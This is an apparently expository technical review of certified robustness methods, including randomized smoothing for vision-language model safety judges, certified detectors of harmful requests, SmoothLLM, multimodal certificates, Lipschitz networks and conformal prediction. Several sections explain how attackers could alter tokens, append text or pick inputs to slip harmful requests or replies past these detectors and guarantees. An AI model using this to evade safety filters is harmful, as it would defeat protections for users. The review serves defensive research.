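Let q be a lower bound on the share of replies that the judge calls harmless, and let e be the judge's error rate. Seferis and colleagues show that the share of replies that really are harmless is at least

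(q − e)/(1 − 2e),

if the judge mistakes harmful replies for harmless ones exactly as often as the reverse. They add that if e is unknown but below one half, and q is above one half, q itself is a valid lower bound.

Both results depend heavily on the assumption that the judge's two error rates are equal. Suppose a judge approves every harmless reply but also approves 40% of harmful ones. If 30% of the replies are harmless, it approves 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 58% of all replies. The majority verdict is then "harmless", even though 70% of the replies are harmful and both error rates are below one half.

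The formula also needs the exact error rate, not an upper limit. With q = 0.95 and e = 0.05, it gives a harmless share of 1 and so an infinite radius. If 0.05 is only an upper limit and the judge made no errors, the harmless share could be 0.95 and the radius only 1.64σ.

A safer rule is to subtract from q the share of all replies that the judge gets wrong, in either direction. With q = 0.95 and 5% of replies misjudged, at least 90% are harmless and the radius is 1.28σ. Estimating this share requires checking a sample of replies to noisy images by hand, because the judge may be less accurate on them than on ordinary text.

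With a good judge, running the model once and blocking any reply labelled harmful takes much less computation than smoothing. An attack on the image could then succeed only by making the model write something harmful that the judge labels harmless. Smoothing limits these attacks too, because once the judge's errors on the original image are known, the event bound applies to replies that are actually harmless.

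Certifying the majority verdict can also be too weak a guarantee, because a user receives only one reply, and almost half of the replies may be harmful at the edge of the certified radius. If 99.9% of replies are harmless without an attack, the majority is guaranteed to stay harmless for perturbations below 3.09σ, but guaranteeing that at least 99% stay harmless requires perturbations below 0.76σ.

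### How many replies does it take?

Generating thousands of replies is slow, so Seferis and colleagues worked out how the radius shrinks with fewer noisy copies. With n copies, the lower bound on p is roughly p − z√(p(1 − p)/n), where z is 3.29 for a failure probability of 0.001. They convert this to a radius with a simple approximation of Φ⁻¹. For values of p above 0.7, the average radius as a share of the radius with unlimited copies is then about

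1 − 1.64z/√n.

This gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The factor 1.64 is a rough average. Using the expression behind it, I get about 1.35 for p = 0.9, 2.5 for p = 0.7 and 2.8 for p = 0.999, so the formula is more reliable for the average over many inputs than for any single one.

They tested it on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, using σ = 0.5 and harmful requests, such as one for instructions on running a scam. The judge was Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, which received only the reply and not the request. With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60% of the radius for 1,000 copies and 50% of that for 10,000, close to the predicted 56% and 49%. Certified accuracy, the share of requests with a correct verdict and a large enough radius, was about 10% lower than with 1,000 copies and 15% lower than with 10,000.

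Some requests had no certificate because the model complied with most of their noisy copies, and a few copies were enough to show this. Llama 3.2 refused more consistently, but its results changed with the number of copies in the same way.

The replies don't depend on one another, so a computer can generate many at once. On four graphics cards, generating up to about 50 replies took 1.6 seconds, roughly as long as generating one. A hundred took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds.

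The certified perturbations are small. At σ = 0.5, 100 copies allow a radius of at most 0.75. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by one step out of 255 is a perturbation of length 1.5.

### When the attacker changes the words

Seferis and colleagues leave changes to the prompt for future work because text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise. Other researchers replace random tokens with blanks (masking) or with other tokens. The certified radius is then the number of tokens an attacker may change.

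Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive the certificate for both kinds of noise. Suppose the noise masks each token with probability β and the attacker changes d tokens. With probability βᵈ, the noise masks all d of them, and the noisy prompt is the same as it would have been without the attack. Otherwise, at least one visible token differs, and in the worst case the attack changes the verdict on every such copy. A verdict with probability p before the attack therefore keeps a probability of at least

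p − (1 − βᵈ).

Even if every noisy copy leads to a harmless reply, this bound with β = 0.25 guarantees only 25% harmless replies after one changed token and 6% after two. To certify that most replies stay harmless after a single change, the noise would have to mask more than half of the prompt, which would usually make it unreadable.

Replacing tokens with random ones helps a little, because a random replacement may match the attacker's token. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same p and β, the radius is at least as large as for masking, provided β is not extremely close to 1. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the two radii are nearly always equal.

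SmoothLLM, a defence that judges the replies to randomly altered prompts, avoids this limit by assuming more about the attack. Its guarantee, given in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, assumes that each altered prompt has a probability α of a harmless reply and uses the binomial distribution to calculate the chance that at least half of N replies are harmless. With α = 0.8 and N = 10, that chance is 99.4%.

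The calculation in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) requires a value for α, however, and nobody knows α for an attack that hasn't been invented. SmoothLLM's guarantee instead assumes that an attack always fails once the noise changes at least a certain number of its characters. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) point out that this rarely holds in practice. They allow a small chance that the attack still works, and estimate that chance from the success rates of known attacks. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it depends on future attacks behaving like past ones.

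### Certifying a detector of harmful requests

Because the bound for replies is weak, Chen and colleagues certify a judgement of the request instead. Their detector is a language model told to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". The smoothed detector flags a request if the model answers "unsafe" on more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies.

Such a low threshold makes sense only if the model almost never flags ordinary requests. The researchers chose it using harmless prompts. If the model flags none of 100,000 noisy copies of a prompt, the true rate at which it flags such copies is below 0.0046%, with 99% confidence. They used the same prompts to set and check the threshold, so their check doesn't show how often the detector would flag new harmless requests. The threshold would also be useless for judging replies, because it would guarantee only that at least 0.0046% of them are harmless.

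The main test used 50 harmful requests, β = 0.1, a million noisy copies of each request and a failure probability of 0.01 per request. A second model repaired the noisy text before the detector read it. The table gives the average number of tokens an attacker could change anywhere in the request without escaping detection.

| Detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
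| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Changing a few words can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so two tokens is not as little as it may sound. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that an attacker could change an average of 2.12 tokens before the harmful meaning might disappear. Switching to GPT-4o to repair the masked text raised the Llama-3-8B detector's average radius from 1.82 to 2.76. A radius above 2.12 isn't necessarily an improvement, because GPT-4o may have restored a harmful meaning that the altered request no longer had.

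The results depend heavily on the threshold. The radius for masking, averaged over three of the detectors, fell from 1.64 to 0.89 when the threshold rose to 1%, and to zero at 10%. A low threshold also means that running the detector takes a lot of computation, because if an attack brings the share of "unsafe" answers down to the threshold, a sample of 10,000 copies will contain no such answer 63% of the time. Computing the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight graphics cards.

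Many attacks leave the request alone and add text after it. For these, the researchers added padding to the end and applied noise with β = 0.25 to everything after the tenth token. With Llama-3-8B and random replacement, the average radius was 6.41 tokens. This radius counts token substitutions in the noisy part and doesn't cover added text of arbitrary length. Neither certificate covers insertions or deletions, which shift all the later tokens.

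With β = 1, the radius in this test becomes infinite, because the detector's verdict then doesn't depend on any text after the tenth token. That verdict is stable but can be wrong. For example, adding "Do not answer this" after the tenth token of a harmful request may make the request harmless, but the verdict would stay the same.

### Synonyms instead of random words

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to keep the noisy text readable. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. The method then makes copies with some of these words replaced by synonyms, discards those whose meaning has drifted, and takes a majority vote over the answers to the rest. Each answer is a category or, for mathematical problems, a final number, so differences in wording don't affect the vote.

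The experiments used ChatGPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples from each of three datasets, with 1,000 noisy copies per example and a failure probability of 0.05. The table gives the average number of words an attacker could change. RanMASK masks words, and SelfDenoise has a language model fill in the masked words.

| Task | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
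| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

CluCERT was also about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, because looking up synonyms takes much less time than generating replacements.

However, these figures are estimates rather than guarantees because the proof has several gaps. The radius measures changes to the shortened text, but one change to the original could alter which words the language model keeps. Discarding noisy copies can also invalidate a certificate, as Khilji and colleagues showed for classifiers.

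The synonyms cause a more basic problem. The proof assumes that once the noise hides a changed word, the noisy text is the same as it would have been without the attack. This is true when the noise replaces the word with a blank, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the noisy copies contain synonyms of "polite", so the change still affects them.

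Wang and colleagues also assume that the model is equally likely to give the right answer whether or not the words an attacker might change are visible. Suppose the noise leaves 4 of 20 words visible and the model is right on 80% of noisy copies. The certificate then covers two changed words under their assumption, but only one in the worst case. It is safer to plan for the worst case because attackers choose the words that matter most.

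### Images and text together

An attacker may change the image and the prompt at the same time. Separate certificates can't simply be combined, because each holds only if the other input stays the same. If changing the prompt can lower a verdict's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, and changing the image can do the same, changing both may bring it below 0.5.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derive a joint certificate for image and text inputs. They add independent noise to each input and rank the noisy pairs by how much more likely the attack makes them. As in the ordinary proof, the worst case is a verdict that holds only on the pairs at the bottom of this ranking. Because the image noise varies continuously, solving an equation with one unknown gives the exact cutoff.

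They tested it on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels a prompt and image as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The 400 test cases came from a collection of hateful memes whose text and image were each safe alone but unsafe together. The threshold was again 0.0046%, and the attacker could add tokens to the end of the prompt.

On 100 cases that at least one method could certify, the joint certificate covered image perturbations up to length 3.76 on average along with one added token, compared with 3.99 for the image-only certificate. The joint certificate's average limit on added tokens was 3.07, compared with 3.26 for the text-only certificate. If the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the prompt, these limits fell to 0.33 and 1.02.

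The large image radii come mainly from the low threshold. At σ = 1, if the model flags half of the noisy copies, the radius is 3.9 for this threshold and zero for a majority vote. Computing the joint certificate took about 500 seconds per case with 10,000 copies, compared with 156 seconds for images alone.

### What a stable verdict leaves open

Certifying a verdict does not guarantee the quality of the outputs that receive it. When a user asks about a medicine, the verdict "harmless" may cover a correct answer, a wrong dose and a string of nonsense, and an attack can replace one with another without changing the verdict. A robot's certified command may also be wrong for the situation.

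Narrower categories would detect more of these changes, but they reduce the radius. If 99% of replies are harmless and 70% give the same advice, the radius is 2.33σ for "harmless" and 0.52σ for the advice. For a laboratory instruction in which every quantity matters, the category has to be so narrow that certifying it is almost as hard as certifying identical text.

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that certificates apply most naturally to single components, such as the part of a model that processes images, and that certifying the whole process up to the generated text remains difficult. The feature certificate of Xia and colleagues covers a single component. Many applications can share it, but it doesn't by itself limit what a language model writes. A certified verdict covers the whole process, but only for the one property the judge checks.

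Center smoothing doesn't need a yes-or-no judgement of generated pictures because it limits the distance between whole outputs, as in the BigGAN experiment. But two pictures can be a small distance apart and still differ in an important way that could be detected with a well-chosen yes-or-no question.

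## Are certificates for every single input worth their cost?

Smoothing has to run the model hundreds or thousands of times to certify one input, whether the output is a pixel's label or the verdict on a chatbot's reply. SegCertify took a minute and a half to certify a street scene, and a detector that normally takes 10 milliseconds would need 20 seconds. But the guarantee covers that particular input, and the method works with almost any existing model because it uses only the model's outputs.

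Some researchers try to reduce computation by building a limit on sensitivity into the network. This still gives a guarantee for each input from a single run, but it requires a new network. Others keep the existing network and accept a guarantee that holds only on average, over inputs or perturbations.

### Building the limit into the network

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a constant for the whole network. Massena and colleagues restrict every layer to a constant of at most 1, so an input perturbation of length 0.1 moves the vector of all pixels' class scores by at most 0.1.

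This gives each pixel a radius. Let M be the gap between its two highest scores. The smallest change that closes the gap lowers the top score by M/2 and raises the runner-up by M/2, which has length M/√2. The label therefore survives every perturbation shorter than

M / (√2 · L).

With M = 0.2 and L = 1, the radius is 0.14. One run of the network gives M for every pixel. The certificate has no failure probability, needs no abstentions and applies to the network itself instead of a smoothed version. A deployed system can compute it without the true labels, for example to find how large an attack would have to be to erase 90% of the pixels the network marked as a polyp.

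On Cityscapes, for an input radius of 0.10, this method certified 81.8% of pixels as correct in about 0.1 seconds per image. SegCertify certified 83.1% with 80 runs but took 62 seconds, hence the reported speed-up of about 600 times.

Running the network seems to take little of those 62 seconds. Going from 60 to 80 runs added 2.3 seconds, and going from 60 to 120 in another test added 3.0 seconds, so 80 runs probably take between 4 and 9 seconds. Most of the rest probably goes to calculating a p-value for each of a million pixels. A p-value depends only on how many copies agree, so a program could compute the few dozen possible values once and look them up. The Lipschitz network would then be perhaps 40 to 90 times faster, instead of 600 times.

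SegCertify can't save much time by using fewer copies. With 60 copies, its certified accuracy fell to 53.5%. Certifying a million pixels requires very small p-values, so at σ = 0.2 almost every pixel would have needed all 60 copies to agree. This is probably why the best result with 60 copies used σ = 0.3, which obscures the image more.

### What a Lipschitz network gives up

A developer can't apply the method to an existing model. Massena and colleagues had to train their own, and they ruled out designs with standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, because those layers have no Lipschitz constant. With batches of 30 images, training was 2.4 times slower than for an ordinary network, but with batches of 100 it was only 1.1 times slower. The Lipschitz-constrained object detector of Lébé and colleagues took about twice as long to train as the ordinary version.

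The constraint also lowers accuracy. With the same architecture, the ordinary network had a mean IoU of 64.6% on Cityscapes and the constrained one 51.8%. That was the most accurate version of the constrained network, and its predictions were too fragile to certify at useful radii. Massena and colleagues changed the training to favour robustness to get the certificates above. They acknowledge that smoothing is hard for their networks to match when it can use many runs or a diffusion model.

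Results are much worse for small classes than for all pixels together. The certified network had an IoU of 47% on the class "person" without an attack. The guaranteed minimum IoU was 32% for an input radius of 0.01, 11% for 0.05 and 4% for 0.10. At that last radius, 81.8% of all pixels had a correct certified label. People cover so few pixels that an attacker can use the whole budget on them. The true minimum may be higher, because the bound is loose.

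### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to predict how large the next one will be. Suppose a model estimates the distance to the car ahead, and its errors in nine earlier cases were

0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 3.0 metres.

If the next case comes from the same source as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the eighth smallest past error, 1.4 metres, is therefore at least 80%. If the model predicts 50 metres, the interval from 48.6 to 51.4 metres contains the true distance with at least 80% probability. For n past cases and a coverage of c, the method uses the error at rank (n + 1)c, rounded up.

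The argument holds for any model, and each new prediction takes only one run. But the 80% is an average over cases. If eight in nine cases are in daylight and the rest are at night, the interval could contain the truth in 90% of the daylight cases and none of the night ones. An attack also invalidates the argument, because an altered input no longer comes from the same source as the earlier ones.

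### Averaging over perturbations

Hashemi and colleagues apply this idea to segmentation by treating random perturbations of a single image as the cases. A first batch of perturbed images gives the typical value and range of every class score. For each image in a second batch, the method records only the largest deviation of any score from its typical value, relative to that score's range. Ranking these deviations gives a limit that applies to all the scores at once. A pixel passes if the lowest possible score for its class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

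In their Cityscapes test, the second batch had 921 images. This gives 99.7% confidence that, for at least 99% of the random perturbations, every pixel that passed keeps its label. The table gives the average share of pixels without a certificate. The figures for SegCertify and its extension with coarser labels come from Anani and colleagues.

| Radius | SegCertify | With coarser labels | Conformal method |
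|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.06% |
| 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.07% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.08% |

Most of this difference arises because Hashemi and colleagues drew their perturbations uniformly at random from all those within the radius. A full-size Cityscapes image has 6.3 million colour values, so a random perturbation of length 0.17 changes a typical value by about 2% of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Even at length 0.82, the typical change is 8% of a step, and rounding the image to ordinary pixel values would remove it. An attacker instead chooses a perturbation that points entirely in the most harmful direction. The chance that a random perturbation has even 1% of its length in that direction is practically zero.

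The method is also slow. It took 210 seconds per image, more than SegCertify with 100 copies. A refined version, which compresses the scores and then accounts separately for what the compression loses, averaged between 6 and 18 minutes on three other datasets. The result is a statement about the unmodified network that leaves out very few pixels but covers only random changes such as sensor noise.

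### Averaging over inputs

A guarantee can hold on average over inputs and still cover the worst perturbation of each one. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) provide such a guarantee with a single noisy copy of each input. They add noise once to every past case and once to the new input, so the cases remain comparable and conformal prediction still works.

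For a given input, let p be the chance, over the noise, that the interval contains the truth. By the event bound, this chance is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) under attack. Nobody knows p for a particular input, only its average over inputs, c, which is the average coverage without an attack. However, the bound is a convex function of p, so its average over inputs is at least its value at c. The average coverage under attack is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − ε/σ).

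To keep 90% coverage under an attack of size ε = σ/2, the user has to aim for 96.3% coverage without an attack. With 99 past cases, this means using the 97th smallest error instead of the 90th. For ε = σ, the user has to use the largest of the 99 errors, and slightly larger attacks require more cases.

A car could use this method to compute an interval for the true value from an altered input in one run, without first certifying how far an attack could have moved the prediction. The proof applies to regression unchanged, but Zargarbashi and colleagues report no regression experiments. In their image classification tests, the method processed 5,000 ImageNet images in under three minutes, while an earlier method with prediction sets of similar size took almost six hours using 128 copies per image.

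The only structured output tested was segmentation on Cityscapes. The method marks every pixel that might belong to a chosen class and limits the average share of the class's pixels it misses to 15% for perturbations of length up to 0.06. For pedestrians, who covered 1.6% of the average image, it had to mark 25% of the image, compared with 19% without protection against attacks.

The masks missed an average of 11% of the pedestrian pixels per image, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across images. If they had missed every pedestrian pixel in 11% of the images and none in the rest, the standard deviation would have been 31 points. Many of the misses must therefore come from a few images where the mask leaves out most of the pedestrian pixels.

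### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues later returned to the problem with proxy certificates, which replace the full smoothing certificate with a test that needs much less compute. In their experiments, a prediction passes the test if the model's confidence on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled inputs and choose the lowest value at which inputs that fail the certificate rarely pass the test.

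The method guarantees that, on average, an attack can change the prediction and still get it approved for at most 5% of inputs. On ImageNet, at an input radius of 0.14, certified accuracy was 48.5%, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing. Approval takes one run instead of 1,950, but the smoothed label still needs 50, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51. The Lipschitz network LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of images at this radius with one run and a guarantee for each image, although its architecture is different.

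The proxy loses more certified accuracy at larger radii. At a radius of 0.50, its certified accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 47.6% for smoothing, and at 0.75 it accepted no inputs. A system can also use the proxy first and run the full certificate only on the inputs the proxy rejects. This certifies about as many inputs as full smoothing, but it is only 2.4 times faster at a radius of 0.14 and 1.3 times faster at 0.50. The inputs the proxy accepts still have only the average guarantee.

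The experiments cover only the classification of images and news articles. Nobody has tested a proxy certificate on boxes, label maps or numbers. The method should extend to any output whose certificate answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a box stays within a stated distance. But it's unclear whether the model's confidence on one noisy copy would be a good enough test for these outputs.

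### Which attackers each guarantee leaves out

All of these methods leave out attacks that exceed the input radius, such as printed patches. The table gives the other gaps.

| Method | Runs per input | What the guarantee averages over | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Hundreds to thousands | The noise | Those who can predict the noise |
| Lipschitz network | 1 | Nothing | None |
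| Conformal method for one image | Over 900 | Random perturbations | Anyone who chooses the perturbation |
| Conformal method with one noisy copy | 1 | Inputs and noise | Those who can predict the noise or choose the inputs |
| Proxy certificate | 51 | Inputs and noise | Those who can predict the noise or choose the inputs |

The main objection to average guarantees is that they can fail on the inputs an attacker would choose. Smoothing also has a failure probability, typically 0.001, but it comes from noise that the defender draws, so it applies to whichever input the attacker picks. The 5% failure rate of a proxy certificate depends on which inputs arrive. If the wrong approvals are concentrated in 5% of all photographs, an attacker who can submit any photograph will submit one of those and succeed every time.

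Zargarbashi and colleagues' measurements show such a concentration. On CIFAR-10, for a radius of 0.12, about 12% of the approved images of cats and deer lacked the full certificate, compared with 4% of the approved images of ships. Among images with a confidence between 0.66 and 0.88, the proxy approved 10% to 11% without a full certificate. Among the 10% of images with the highest confidence, it did so for only 0.1%. An attacker who knows the model can look for images in the 0.66 to 0.88 range.

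Repeated attempts are also a problem, because the proxy draws fresh noise each time. If an altered image has a 5% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. With a failure probability of 0.001 per attempt, that chance is 2%.

Average guarantees are easier to defend when the attacker can't choose which inputs to attack. Someone who tampers with the cameras of a fleet of cars doesn't decide what the cars drive past, so the average describes how often the fleet will fail. But an attacker who can wait for a suitable scene does have some choice.

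### What to measure before choosing

The time available for a decision, divided by the time for one run of the network, gives the number of runs smoothing can use. If a camera delivers ten images a second and each run takes 0.05 seconds, one graphics card has time for only two runs per image, which rules out smoothing. A hospital that can wait ten minutes for the analysis of a scan has time for thousands of runs, so it has little reason to accept an average guarantee or a less accurate network.

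If both smoothing and a Lipschitz network are fast enough, the comparison should use the same images, radius and hardware, and measure performance on the objects that matter. Massena and colleagues compared the two by overall pixel accuracy, which hardly depends on pedestrians. They computed the worst-case IoU for "person" only for their own network, so their results don't show which method segments people more robustly.

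An average guarantee should come with the rate of wrong approvals in the worst group of inputs, measured against an attacker who can choose the input and try again. This rate should be a share of approvals, not of all inputs. If a system approves 56% of its inputs and wrongly approves 5% of all inputs, about 9% of its approvals are wrong.

Whether a 5% limit on wrong approvals is acceptable depends on how harmful a wrong approval is compared with an abstention. At that limit, a service that checks a million images a day could wrongly approve 50,000 of them. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using proxy certificates for tasks where some errors are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.
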